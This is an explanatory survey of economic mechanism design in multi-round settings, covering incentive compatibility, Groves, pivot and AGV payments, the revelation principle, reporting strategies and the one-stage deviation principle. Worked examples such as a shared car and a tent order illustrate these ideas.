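# Truthful reporting in mechanisms with several rounds

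## Types, reports and truthful mechanisms in a single round

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for a decision when the people it affects have information that the rule-maker lacks. A town council planning a bridge does not know what the bridge is worth to each resident, and an auctioneer does not know how much each bidder would pay. Both have to ask, and people may lie if that gets them a better result. Leonid Hurwicz started the field in 1960 and in 1972 introduced incentive compatibility, the property that people serve their own interests by answering honestly. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, dates the theory's wide use in economics from that 1972 work.

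In the simplest case, everyone answers once, and the rules then produce a decision and some payments. Many procedures have several rounds, but nearly all the concepts for analysing them come from the single-round case.

### Agents, types and reports

An agent is a participant who holds private information, and the agent's type is that information, such as how much a resident values the bridge. A report is the type an agent claims to have, true or false. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agents' messages, such as bids, votes or offers, into a decision and payments. In a direct mechanism, the designer, who sets the rules, asks each agent only for a type.

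Most of the theory assumes a quasilinear payoff, which is value minus payment:

vᵢ(x, θᵢ) − pᵢ

Here x is the decision, θᵢ is the type of agent i, and pᵢ is what agent i pays (a negative pᵢ is money received). If the bridge is worth 10 to a resident who pays 7 towards it, her payoff is 3. The formula also assumes private values, since vᵢ depends on no type but agent i's own. Bidders for an oil field may not fit this assumption, because a rival's survey could change what the field is worth to everyone. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, regard quasilinear payoffs with independent private values as by far the best understood setting. "Independent" means that one agent's type carries no information about another's.

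### Four senses in which truth can be optimal

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. According to Maskin, William Vickrey showed in 1961 that with private values the object goes to the buyer who values it most. If it is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Ben, and both bid those values, Ann wins and pays 6.

A **dominant strategy** is one that is optimal whatever the other agents do. Bidding 10 is dominant for Ann. Her bid decides whether she wins, but the price is always Ben's bid, so she wants to win whenever Ben bids less than 10 and to lose whenever he bids more. A bid of 10 achieves both. Bidding 8 instead would change the outcome only if Ben bid between 8 and 10, and against a bid of 9 she would miss a profit of 1. Bidding 12 would change the outcome only if Ben bid between 10 and 12, and against a bid of 11 she would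 win at a loss of 1.

In a **Nash equilibrium**, each agent's strategy is optimal given the strategies the others actually use. Bids of 10 and 6 are a Nash equilibrium because Ben could win only by bidding above 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 6 to him. Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than dominance, and the same auction also has Nash equilibria with false bids.

In a **Bayesian equilibrium**, agents do not know one another's types. Each agent holds probabilities over the others' types, and every type of every agent maximises its expected payoff given the others' strategies. Suppose Ann's value is 10 in a second-price auction, and she thinks that Ben's value is equally likely to be 6 or 14 and that he bids truthfully. Bidding 10 then gives her ½ × 4 = 2 on average, and no other bid gives more. Truthful bidding does worse in a first-price auction, where the winner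 pays her own bid, because a bidder who bids her full value never makes a profit. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, each bids half her value in equilibrium.

In an **ex post equilibrium**, each agent's strategy remains optimal once everyone's type is known, provided that the others followed their strategies. Ann does not regret bidding 10, whether Ben's value turns out to be 6 or 14. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) call this a uniform equilibrium and prove in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* that, with private values, truth is ex post optimal exactly when it is dominant. Truthful opponents can send any possible report, depending on their types, and with private values their types affect Ann only through those reports. So if truth is best for her against every truthful opponent, it is best against every report. The argument fails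 for the oil field, because the same report about the ground leaves the bidder with different prospects depending on whether it is true.

If truthful reporting is dominant, it is also ex post optimal, and if it is ex post optimal, it is optimal on average under any probabilities. But it can be optimal on average under particular probabilities without being ex post optimal, and ex post optimal without being dominant. The term "incentive compatible" is therefore ambiguous unless the sense is specified. Hurwicz meant dominance, and much later work uses the weaker Bayesian sense.

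### Groves, pivot and AGV payments

Two papers showed that a community can provide a public good at the efficient level when payoffs are quasilinear. Before 1970, economists generally believed this was impossible, because people would understate what the good was worth to them and let others pay.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a company whose head allocates resources among divisions based on their managers' reports. A manager who cares only about the division's own profit may gain by lying. Groves added to each manager's reward the profit that the head expects from all the other divisions, minus a constant. Each manager then wants to maximize the company's total profit, as the head does.

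In general form, the designer picks the decision x that maximises the total reported value. Each agent i receives the sum of the values that the others report for x, minus an amount hᵢ that may depend on the others' reports but not on the agent's own. With r standing for reports, agent i ends up with

vᵢ(x, θᵢ) + Σ vⱼ(x, rⱼ) − hᵢ

where the sum runs over everyone except i. The designer, meanwhile, chooses x to maximise vᵢ(x, rᵢ) + Σ vⱼ(x, rⱼ). If the agent reports truthfully, the designer maximises exactly the part of the agent's payoff that depends on x. This holds whether the others' reports are true or false, so truth is dominant. The converse also holds when the range of possible types is rich enough: a mechanism that always picks the efficient decision and makes truth dominant must use payments of this form.

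Suppose a bridge costs 15 and is worth 10 to Ann, 6 to Ben and 2 to a third resident, Cy. The total of 18 exceeds the cost, so the council should build. In the simplest Groves scheme, each resident pays the cost minus the others' reported values. Ann pays 15 − 8 = 7, Ben pays 15 − 12 = 3, and Cy receives 1. Each resident's payoff is 3, the whole net gain from the bridge, so each wants the council to make the right decision. But the council collects only 9, which is 6 less than the bridge costs.

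The pivot version chooses hᵢ so that agents pay only for changing the outcome. Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) assigns each person a share of the cost and adds a charge for the effect of their report on the decision. With shares of 5 each, Ann gains a net 5 from the bridge, Ben gains 1 and Cy loses 3. Without Ann, the total would be −2 and the council would not build. Her report changes the decision, which costs the others 2, so she pays 5 + 2 = 7. Neither Ben nor Cy changes the outcome, so each pays 5. Cy could not do better by lying. He could block the bridge only by claiming that it harms him, and he would then owe 6, the net gain the other two would lose.

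*Incentive-based Decentralization* states the general principle of charging each person the cost that their choice imposes on everyone else, or paying them the benefit it brings. The second-price auction is an example. If Ann stayed away, Ben would get an object worth 6 to him, so Ann pays 6.

The pivot scheme collects 17 for a bridge that costs 15. Clarke's contributions always cover the cost and often exceed it. If the council shares the excess among the residents, their reports affect their refunds and truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy, but throwing the excess away makes the scheme inefficient.

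d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, found a way to make the payments sum to zero by giving up dominance for the Bayesian sense. In what economists now call the AGV mechanism, an agent receives the value that the others can *expect* to get, given the agent's report, in place of the value that they actually report. Write gᵢ(rᵢ) for that expectation, which the designer computes from commonly known probabilities on the assumption that the others are truthful. Agent i receives gᵢ(rᵢ), and the other n − 1 agents pay for it in equal parts. Every sum paid out is thus also a sum collected, and the budget balances. Agent i's own report affects only gᵢ, which equals on average what a Groves scheme would pay, so truth maximises the agent's expected payoff.

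For example, a piano will go to Ann or Ben, whoever reports the higher value. It is worth 10 or 4 to Ann and 6 or 2 to Ben, with equal chances.

| Report | What the other can expect to get | g |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 10 | Ben never gets the piano | 0 |
| Ann: 4 | Ben gets it half the time, worth 6 | 3 |
| Ben: 6 | Ann gets it half the time, worth 10 | 5 |
| Ben: 2 | Ann always gets it, worth 10 or 4 | 7 |

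If Ann's true value is 10 and Ben's is 6, Ann gets the piano, receives 0 and pays Ben 5. Before she knows Ben's report, she expects to pay him 6, the mean of 5 and 7. Reporting truthfully gives her an expected payoff of 10 − 6 = 4, while falsely reporting a value of 4 would give her ½ × 10 + 3 − 6 = 2.

The same example shows two drawbacks of balancing the budget. If Ben reports 2, Ann gets the piano with either report, and claiming 4 brings her an extra 3, so reporting truthfully is optimal for her only if she does not know his report. If Ann values the piano at 4, she expects ½ × 4 + 3 − 6 = −1 and would rather stay out, so the scheme works only if participation is compulsory. The balancing formula also assumes that an agent's beliefs about the others do not depend on the agent's own type. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that, with finitely many types, a weaker condition on beliefs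 is enough. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, extended the method to a population whose values are affected by a common shock, but found that efficiency with a balanced budget then conflicts with even a weak requirement of robustness.

### The revelation principle

Real institutions use bids, haggling and votes, but the revelation principle justifies studying direct mechanisms instead. By this principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and the outcome is the same. Allan Gibbard gave the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium.

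To prove this, take any mechanism and one of its equilibria, and let m(t) be the message that an agent of type t sends in that equilibrium. Build a direct mechanism in which the designer takes each reported type t, works out m(t), and applies the old rules to those messages. An agent of type t who reports some other type t′ gets what the message m(t′) would have brought in the old mechanism. The agent could have sent m(t′) there and would not have gained by it, so the agent does not gain by reporting t′ here. As Myerson (2007) writes in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". For the first-price auction above, the direct mechanism halves each reported value and enters the result as the bid, so a bidder has no reason to shade her report.

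This lets a researcher find the limits of what any institution can achieve by searching among truthful direct mechanisms alone. In Myerson's example, an object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 100 or 20 to the buyer, each with probability one half. If a mediator always splits the difference between the reported values, a seller whose value is 0 expects 30 from honesty, ½ × 10 + ½ × 50, but 45 from claiming 80, since half the time the object will sell for 90. Under the best truthful plan that treats the two sides alike, the object sells for 50 when both sides are eager (values 0 and 100). When only one side is eager, it sells with probability 5/6 at the other side's value, 20 or 80. The seller with value 0 now expects 33.33 whether honest or lying. Since every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure has a truthful counterpart, no bargaining procedure can do better than the best truthful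 plan.

The revelation principle guarantees that truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but the mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes. Myerson extended the principle to mechanisms with several stages, where the argument must account for what agents learn along the way.

### Three ways in which several rounds arise

A gym member knows in January what a visit is worth to her and can only guess what it will be worth in June. Bergemann and Välimäki use gym memberships and mobile phone contracts as examples of changing types, which they treat as the distinguishing feature of dynamic mechanism design. If the gym asks again in June, the January report may affect the June terms, so a member can plan a false report now together with another one later. The designer therefore has to make truth optimal in each round, given what the member knows by then and taking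 into account everything she might report afterwards, rather than only comparing truth with a single lie.

**A fixed type reported in turn or in parts.** In a house sale, a mediator may ask the buyer first and let the seller hear the answer. The traders' values stay the same, but the seller knows more when reporting. Myerson points out that his best plan depends on the two traders talking to the mediator separately. A seller with value 0 who learned that the buyer had reported 100 would get 50 by reporting honestly and 5/6 × 80, about 67, by claiming 80. The designer may also ask for a type piece by piece, for instance by announcing a series of prices and asking how much an agent would buy at each. Even Groves payments may then no longer make truth-telling dominant, because the others' later answers may respond to an agent's earlier ones. *Truth-telling, dominant strategies, and iterative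 Groves mechanisms (1986)* proves that truth-telling remains dominant when a company allocates resources through such a series of prices. Earlier work on a wider class of step-by-step procedures had shown only that truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium.

**A fixed type reported repeatedly until the reports settle.** Friends choosing a date in an online poll can see one another's answers and change their own, and the poll ends when nobody wants to make another change. The question is whether and where the changes stop, and whether the reports at that point are true. In a case Clarke describes, two people share the cost of a public good in proportion to the demand each declares, and each adjusts that declaration in response to the other's. They stop when neither wants to change alone, but at that point both understate their demand and too little of the good is provided.

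## How a strategy profile determines the sequence of reports

When each agent reports only once, a strategy specifies a report for each type. Over several rounds, an agent can also react to information revealed along the way, which depends on what everyone reported earlier. Predicting the reports therefore requires a description of how each agent would respond to anything that might happen, and a way to derive the actual sequence of reports from these descriptions.

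### Rules, types and the order of events

In a multi-round direct mechanism, the designer asks every agent for a type in each round t. Let θᵢₜ be agent i's true type in round t, rᵢₜ the type that agent i reports, and rₜ the list of all agents' reports in that round. The designer commits in advance to three rules:

- a decision rule, xₜ = χₜ(r₁, …, rₜ)
- a payment rule, pᵢₜ = ψᵢₜ(r₁, …, rₜ)
- a disclosure rule, dᵢₜ = Dᵢₜ(r₁, …, rₜ), which gives what agent i learns at the end of the round

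Each rule may use all the reports so far but not the true types, which the designer never sees. A single-round mechanism needs no disclosure rule, because nobody can act on the disclosed information afterwards. Segal and Toikka (2007), in *Revenue Equivalence, Profit Maximization, and Transparency in Dynamic Mechanisms*, therefore treat disclosure as specific to dynamic mechanisms, and define a mechanism in general by its possible messages, outcomes and disclosure policy.

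Decisions may influence how types change, although the designer does not choose the probabilities that govern the change. In the model of Bergemann and Välimäki, agent i's next type has probabilities Fᵢ(θᵢ,ₜ₊₁ | θᵢₜ, xₜ), which depend on the current type and decision. For example, an employer learns how productive a worker is only in the periods when she employs him, so hiring him changes what she will know next. Athey and Segal (2007), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, let the probabilities depend on the whole past, so their model covers a buyer who forms a habit by consuming. For some of their results they also assume independent types, meaning that one agent's private information affects another's later types only through public decisions. A fixed type is the special case in which the next type always equals the current one.

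A round then runs as follows:

1. Each agent privately learns the current type.
2. All agents report at the same time.
3. The rules turn the reports so far into a decision and payments.
4. Each agent learns what the disclosure rule provides.
5. Types change, and the next round begins.

Agent i's payoff is the sum over all rounds of δᵗ[vᵢ(xₜ, θᵢₜ) − pᵢₜ], where the discount factor δ makes later rounds count for less.

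Some models include information that nobody has to report. In *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (2026), all agents see a verifiable public state at the start of each round. Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2018) study search advertising in *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes*. The search engine and the advertiser both see whether a user clicks on an advertisement, but only the advertiser sees whether the user then buys anything, so the search engine has to ask only about purchases.

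### Histories and reporting strategies

If all reports and decisions are public, the public history at the start of round t is

hₜ = (r₁, x₁, …, rₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁)

Agent i's private history hᵢₜ adds the agent's own types up to and including θᵢₜ. These are the definitions of Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, who define a reporting strategy as a rule that gives a report for every private history:

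rᵢₜ = σᵢₜ(hᵢₜ)

A strategy must specify a report for every history, including histories that could arise only if the agent departed from the strategy. For example, a strategy of always telling the truth must also specify what to report after a lie.

When reports are confidential, agents have less information on which to base their own reports. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014), an agent's report can depend only on the agent's own types, earlier reports and allocations. In the advertising model, the seller's history contains everyone's reports but no private types, while an advertiser's history contains her own types and reports but nobody else's.

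Strategies can also be random. In the single-agent model of *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025), a strategy gives the probability that the agent takes part in each round and, if so, the probability of each message. Agents who collude can pool what they know, and *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* defines a coordinated strategy that maps a group's joint information to reports for all its members.

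### Building the report path

A strategy does not give an agent's reports directly as a function of types, because the histories it depends on contain earlier reports. One has to work forwards from the first round:

- Round one: each agent reports rᵢ₁ = σᵢ₁(θᵢ₁). These reports fix the decision x₁ and the disclosures dᵢ₁.
- Round two: each agent now knows θᵢ₁, rᵢ₁, dᵢ₁ and the new type θᵢ₂. Putting these into σᵢ₂ gives rᵢ₂, and the reports of both rounds fix x₂ and the disclosures dᵢ₂.
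- Every later round works the same way, with longer histories.

Athey and Segal carry out this construction for one agent at a time, taking the others' reports as given. They call the result a strategic plan. The plan, written ρᵢ, gives agent i's report in round t as a function of the agent's types up to round t and the others' reports up to round t − 1. Its entry for round t is what σᵢₜ gives when the earlier entries of ρᵢ are used as the agent's own past reports. Segal and Toikka include the disclosure rule in the same recursion, so the agent's own messages partly determine what the agent later learns.

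Two strategies that lead to the same plan bring the same decisions and payments, whatever the others do, so the agent's expected payoff depends only on the plan. If the others report truthfully, a lying agent gets what an honest agent would get under altered rules, in which the designer first runs the agent's true types through ρᵢ and then applies the original rules. This is the substitution behind the revelation principle, applied to a whole sequence of reports.

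In each round, types depend only on decisions from earlier rounds, reports depend on types, and decisions depend on reports, so the dependence is not circular. One can therefore calculate the probability of any path by starting with the probabilities of the first types and multiplying forwards, round by round. For an infinite number of rounds, Athey and Segal use the Tulcea product theorem from probability theory to show that these steps define exactly one probability distribution. A different strategy generally leads to different decisions, and therefore to a different distribution over true types as well as reports.

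Pavan, Segal and Toikka describe the same process with the chance events separated out. Any type process can be generated from the first types and a series of independent random shocks to each agent, which do not depend on anyone's behaviour. Given the first types and the shocks, a profile of non-random strategies determines a single report path.

### Two agents, two weeks

Suppose Ann and Ben share a car for two weeks. Each week, both privately learn whether their need for it is low (L) or high (H), and both report L or H at the same time. If only one of them reports H, that person gets the car. If the reports are the same, Ann gets it. The car is worth 12 to someone of type H and 8 to someone of type L. Whoever gets the car pays 5 towards upkeep if they reported H and nothing if they reported L. They then see each other's reports.

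In the first week, each person is equally likely to be type L or type H. Whoever has the car runs their errands, and is type H the next week with probability ¼. Whoever goes without the car keeps the same type with probability ¾.

Say Ann is H in the first week, gets the car and is then L. Ben's type is the same in both weeks. Consider three strategies for Ann while Ben reports truthfully:

- She tells the truth in both weeks.
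- She claims H in both weeks, whatever her type.
- She tells the truth in the first week. In the second she claims H if both of them reported H the week before, and otherwise tells the truth.

The table shows the reports, with Ann's before Ben's.

| Ann's strategy | If Ben is H in both weeks | If Ben is L in both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | HH, then LH | HL, then LL |
| Always H | HH, then HH | HL, then HL |
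| H if both reported H | HH, then HH | HL, then LL |

In the top left cell, the strategies give HH in the first week, so Ann gets the car. She now knows that Ben reported H, but a truthful report doesn't depend on this. She then reports L, Ben reports H, and Ben gets the car. With either of her other strategies, she keeps the car and pays the fee again. If Ben is L, her conditional strategy gives the same reports as truthful reporting, while always reporting H costs her an unnecessary 5. A single path isn't enough to identify Ann's strategy, because each cell in the bottom row matches one above it.

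Here the true types were the same under all three strategies because Ann got the car in the first week each time. If instead she is L and Ben is H, Ben gets the car if both report truthfully, and he is H again the next week with probability ¼. If Ann claims H, she gets the car, and the probability that Ben is H the next week rises to ¾. The true types in the second week can therefore differ between her false path and her truthful path.

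When Ann and Ben both report truthfully, all sixteen possible paths can occur. The path HH, LH has probability ¼ × ¾ × ¾ = 9/64, because both must start at H, Ann must drop to L and Ben must stay at H. The path HH, HH has probability 3/64. If Ann always claims H, only four paths can occur, and HH, HH has probability 3/8. With her conditional strategy, HH, HH has probability 3/16, and the twelve paths that do not begin with HH are exactly as likely as under truthful reporting.

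### How many plans an agent has

In one week, Ann has four plans: report the truth, always report L, always report H, or always report the opposite of the truth. To make truth optimal, a designer has to ensure that none of the other three gives her a higher payoff than the truth.

Over two weeks with public reports, Ann's second report can depend on her type in each week and on Ben's first report, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. She can report L or H in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for her second report. Combined with the 4 possible rules for her first report, that makes 4 × 256 = 1,024 plans. The designer now has to rule out 1,023 alternatives to the truthful plan.

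Most of the increase comes from what Ann learns about Ben. If she learned nothing about him between the reports, her second report could depend only on her own two types, which leaves 4 × 2⁴ = 64 plans. Having her report one type at a time also protects the designer somewhat. If the car had no effect on types, and Ann knew both of hers at the start and reported them together, she could choose any of four pairs of reports for each of four pairs of types, which makes 256 plans. Pavan, Segal and Toikka make the general point that an agent who has to report each piece of information before learning the next has fewer ways to lie than one who knows everything at once.

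### What agents learn from disclosures and decisions

If the designer discloses less, participants cannot base their lies on the missing information. In the car example, suppose Ann has truthfully reported H, has used the car and is now L. Claiming H again would get her the car for certain, with a payoff of 8 − 5 = 3. Reporting L would get it free, but only if Ben also reports L. If she does not know his first report, the chance of that is ½ and her expected payoff from honesty is 4, so she does better to tell the truth. If she knows that he reported H, the chance is ¼ and honesty yields only 2, so she does better to lie. If she knows that he reported L, honesty yields 6. Publishing the reports therefore lets her gain by lying if Ben's first report was H and telling the truth if it was L.

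The designer cannot keep everything secret, though, because Ann can see whether she has the car. If she reported L, she gets the car if Ben also reported L and not if he reported H, so she learns his report. If she reported H, she gets the car whatever Ben reported, so she learns nothing about his report. If this is all she can infer, she has 400 plans, compared with 64 under complete secrecy and 1,024 under public reports.

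Athey and Segal give an example in which a decision fully reveals one agent's type. A buyer and a seller trade in two periods, and only the seller knows how much the goods cost to produce. The efficient quantity in the first period is different for each seller type, so the buyer can infer the type from the amount delivered. She can do this before she reports her own value for the second period, even if the designer never publishes the seller's report.

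How much a designer can hide depends on the type of decision. Segal and Toikka separate the part of a decision that an agent observes from the part that the designer can conceal. With private goods, an agent sees at least her own consumption, and with a public good she may see everyone's. Payments can also reveal information, but Pavan, Segal and Toikka note that in a mechanism with a known last round the designer can postpone them all until the end.

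The designer therefore has two reasonable ways to set the disclosure rule. The first is to reveal only what agents must see anyway, which leaves the fewest lies to prevent. Segal and Toikka point out that some decision rules work only under such confidentiality. The second is to publish every report and look for payments that make truthful reporting optimal even then. Athey and Segal take this approach, as do Bergemann and Välimäki. It is harder to achieve, but the resulting mechanism remains truthful whatever agents find out about earlier reports, including through leaks.

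Much of the earlier literature avoided the difficulty by studying settings in which an agent learns nothing useful about others. Athey and Segal list the main ones: only one agent has private information, there are so many agents that their total is predictable, or each round's types are independent of the last and nothing else links the rounds. In the last case, what Ann learns about Ben today does not help her tomorrow.

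### Truthful strategies and truthful paths

A truthful path is a sequence of reports that match the true types. Many strategies produce such a path. In the car example with public reports, Ann's second report can depend on her own first report, her two types and Ben's first report, which makes sixteen private histories. In eight of them, her first report was true. A strategy that gives true reports in the first week and in those eight histories leads to a truthful path for certain. The other eight histories arise only after she has lied, and a strategy can specify reports for them in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so 256 strategies count as one truthful plan.

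Pavan, Segal and Toikka call all such strategies on-path truthful. *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations* uses a stricter definition, under which a truth-telling strategy reports the true type in every period. Only one of Ann's 256 strategies meets this definition. The two definitions lead to the same reports as long as the agent starts out honest.

They differ in what they require after a lie, and an agent who has lied once may do best to lie again. Suppose the rules fined anyone whose report changed from one week to the next. If Ann had falsely claimed L in the first week and was H in the second, she might well claim L again to avoid the fine. Her strategy could include this second lie and still be on-path truthful.

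Some equilibrium concepts require a strategy to be optimal after every history, including those that should never arise. One is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which agents also update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever possible. Athey and Segal show how to meet the requirement when types are independent, each round has finitely many types and decisions, and every type is always possible. They start with truthful strategies that form a Bayesian equilibrium. An agent learns nothing about the others from its own lie, so its beliefs about them don't change. Athey and Segal then replace whatever the strategy prescribes after a lie with the best continuation given those beliefs. Agents still report truthfully on the equilibrium path, because the replaced part is used only after a lie.

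A designer can ask for a fixed type again in every round. In the mechanism of Kakade and colleagues, an advertiser's initial type never changes, yet she reports it in each round along with her latest private experience. The repetition is redundant if she is honest, but it lets her correct an earlier misreport, so the designer can ask her to be truthful even after a lie.

A truthful path need not settle. With honest reports, Ann's and Ben's second pair of reports differs from their first with probability 23/32 because their needs change. If both always claimed H, their reports would never change. When types can change, one therefore can't infer honesty from constant reports or lying from changing ones. A truthful path is certain to stay constant from the first round only if types are fixed, so the question of whether revised reports settle belongs to that case. For changing types, Bergemann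 and Välimäki give the example of firms whose costs follow θᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = γθᵢₜ + εᵢ,ₜ₊₁, where ε is a new random shock each round. An honest firm would keep reporting new costs as long as the shocks continued.

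## What it means for truth to be optimal in every round

An agent who reports over several rounds can judge at different times whether the truth is her best report, and a report that looked best in January may look like a mistake in June. Economists therefore distinguish several grades of incentive compatibility, which differ in what the agent knows when she makes this judgment and in how the other agents behave.

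### Five grades of incentive compatibility

| Grade | Truth is optimal for an agent who knows | The other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian from the outset | her first type | report truthfully |
| Interim | in each round, her own types so far and whatever the mechanism has revealed | report truthfully |
| Periodic ex post | in each round, everyone's types up to that round | report truthfully |
| Full ex post | everyone's types in all rounds, including her own future ones | report truthfully |
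| Dominant | everyone's types in all rounds | follow any strategies at all |

Each grade implies the ones above it in the table as long as the agent has been honest so far, but cases where she has already lied need separate treatment.

Athey and Segal mainly use the Bayesian grade, in which each agent picks a complete reporting strategy before the mechanism starts. If truth is optimal at that point, it is also optimal at every later history that a truthful agent reaches with positive probability, because if she could gain by lying there, she could have included that lie in her strategy from the start. But the Bayesian grade places no restriction on histories with probability zero, and when types are continuous, every particular history has probability zero.

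The interim version requires truthful reporting to be optimal at each history, given the agent's beliefs there. Pavan, Segal and Toikka define it through perfect Bayesian equilibrium and impose two conditions on beliefs. An agent's own true types do not affect what she believes about the others, and she always believes that the others have been honest. Pavan, Segal and Toikka have to assume the second condition because Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after an event of probability zero.

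Bergemann and Välimäki's periodic ex post condition requires truth-telling to be a best response for any history and any current types of the other agents. Athey and Segal use almost the same idea, which they call "within-period ex post equilibrium." In such an equilibrium, an agent would still tell the truth if she could read the others' current reports before sending her own.

In an earlier version of their work, Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2008) consider a requirement stronger than periodic ex post but weaker than full ex post. Truth must remain optimal even if an agent learns all the other agents' current and future types at the start, though not her own future types.

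### The inequality for a single round

Let Vᵢ be the highest expected payoff that agent i can get from the next round onwards while the others report truthfully. It depends on the private history with which she enters that round. Truth is optimal for her in round t if, for every false report she could send,

vᵢ(x, θᵢₜ) − pᵢₜ + δE[Vᵢ(h)] ≥ vᵢ(x′, θᵢₜ) − p′ᵢₜ + δE[Vᵢ(h′)]

The left side contains the decision x, the payment pᵢₜ and the next private history h that follow a true report. The right side contains those that follow the lie. A lie can therefore affect the agent only through today's decision, today's payment and the terms on which she enters the next round. Her true type θᵢₜ appears on both sides because it determines how much she values a decision, whatever she has reported. Together with the decision, it also determines the probabilities of her next type.

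Under interim incentive compatibility, both sides of the inequality are averages over the others' current types, weighted by agent i's beliefs about them. Under periodic ex post incentive compatibility, the inequality must hold for each possible list of the others' current types, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the future.

### Why full ex post optimality is usually too strong

Suppose a shop makes tents to order in May for a trip in June. A tent is worth 60 to Ann if she goes and nothing if she does not. In May she privately knows whether her probability of going is ¾ ("likely") or ¼ ("unlikely"). In June she learns whether she is going. If she reports "likely", the shop makes her a tent and charges her 30.

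In May, reporting the truth is optimal for Ann. If she is likely to go, the tent gives her ¾ × 60 − 30 = 15 on average. If she is unlikely to go, reporting "likely" would give her ¼ × 60 − 30 = −15 on average. But if she truthfully reports "likely" and ends up staying at home, she has lost 30 and wishes she had reported "unlikely".

No other payments would remove this regret while keeping the same rule for making tents. If the price depended on a second report in June, Ann would send whichever report cost her less, since by then she would already have a tent or not. So the price of having a tent must be a single number. It must be at least 60 to prevent regret among unlikely travellers who do go, and at most 0 to prevent regret among likely travellers who stay at home. Bergemann and Välimäki call their own requirement "periodic" because an agent may later learn something that makes her wish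 she had reported differently.

Full ex post optimality is possible in some settings. Athey and Segal give the case in which past decisions affect neither payoffs nor types, and the best decision in each round depends only on the types known by then. In that case, later types cannot make anyone regret an earlier truthful report.

### Why private values no longer give dominance

With private values, truthful reporting that is ex post optimal is also dominant in a single round, but not necessarily over several. Suppose Ann and Ben bid in two second-price auctions, one after the other, and each object is worth 10 to Ann. If Ben bids truthfully, Ann can do no better than to bid 10 each time, even if she knows all his values in advance.

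Suppose Ben bids 6 in the first auction, and bids 0 in the second if he won the first and 100 if he lost it. If Ann bids 10 in the first, she wins, gains 4 and loses the second auction. If she bids 5, she loses the first auction but gets the second object for nothing and gains 10. Truth is therefore full ex post optimal but not dominant. Hiding the bids would not make it dominant, because Ben only needs to know whether he won.

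Ben is not being truthful here, because his second bid depends on Ann's first bid and not on his own value. Athey and Segal call such responses "pathological", and they and Bergemann and Välimäki require only periodic ex post optimality. An agent must then trust the others to be honest, which she need not do in a single second-price auction.

Dominance also has a weaker version, in which truth is optimal against any behaviour by the others but only on average over the agent's own future types. This version does not imply full ex post optimality. For example, Ann faces no other agents when she orders her tent, so truth is dominant for her in this weaker sense, but she may still regret her report.

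### Contingent deviations

A contingent deviation is a plan to lie only if certain information emerges during the mechanism. In a single round, an agent can only pretend to be another type. Pavan, Segal and Toikka explain in the earlier version of their paper that, over several rounds, she can condition each lie on her past types, her past reports and what she has inferred about the others. Athey and Segal note that every such contingency adds incentive constraints, and use a trading example to show how payments that work in a single round can fail because of these constraints.

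The shared car example from the previous section shows why it is not enough to check unconditional lies. When Ann has used the car and is now L, she gets 4 on average from honesty and 3 from claiming H again whatever Ben first reported. But she gets 4.5 from claiming H only if Ben's first report was H. Truthful reporting therefore meets the interim grade here if the disclosure rule keeps Ben's report secret, but not if it makes the report public.

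Several rounds can also help the designer, because a long record of reports can reveal lies. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* studies a single agent whose allocation can depend on the whole record, and finds that the designer only needs to discourage undetectable deviations, which are lies that leave each type reported as often as it truly occurs. Suppose Ann is H in half of all weeks and gets a free car whenever she reports H. The car is worth 12 to her as an H and 8 as an L, so in a single week she would always report H. Over many weeks, a designer who knows the probabilities will notice that she never reports L. If she has to report H half the time to escape notice, she does best to report it in the weeks when the car is worth 12. Discouraging only undetectable deviations is a weaker requirement than incentive compatibility in each week alone, but it relies on the designer knowing how often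 each type should occur.

### Checking one lie at a time

In the car example, Ann has 1,023 alternatives to the truthful plan over two weeks. By the one-stage deviation principle, truth is optimal after every history if no agent, at any history, can gain by lying in the current round and telling the truth from then on. Ann has two histories in the first week and sixteen in the second, with one lie available at each, so the designer needs only 18 comparisons for her.

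This works with a fixed number of rounds because the lies in any plan can be removed one round at a time, starting with the last. In the last round where the plan prescribes a lie, the agent would do at least as well at each history by telling the truth, so those lies can be replaced with the truth. Repeating this step removes every lie without lowering the agent's payoff, so the original plan could not have done better than telling the truth.

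When there are infinitely many rounds, a plan may have no last lie to start from, so the argument also needs payoffs in the distant future to matter little. Then, if an endless plan of lies gained something, cutting it off after enough rounds and returning to the truth would keep most of the gain, which the argument for a fixed number of rounds rules out. Without this condition the principle can fail. Suppose a lie in round t lowers the payoff by 1/2ᵗ, and anyone who lies in every round gets a prize worth 5. Every plan that lies and eventually returns to the truth for good loses, but lying in every round loses only 1 in total and wins the prize, for a net gain of 4.

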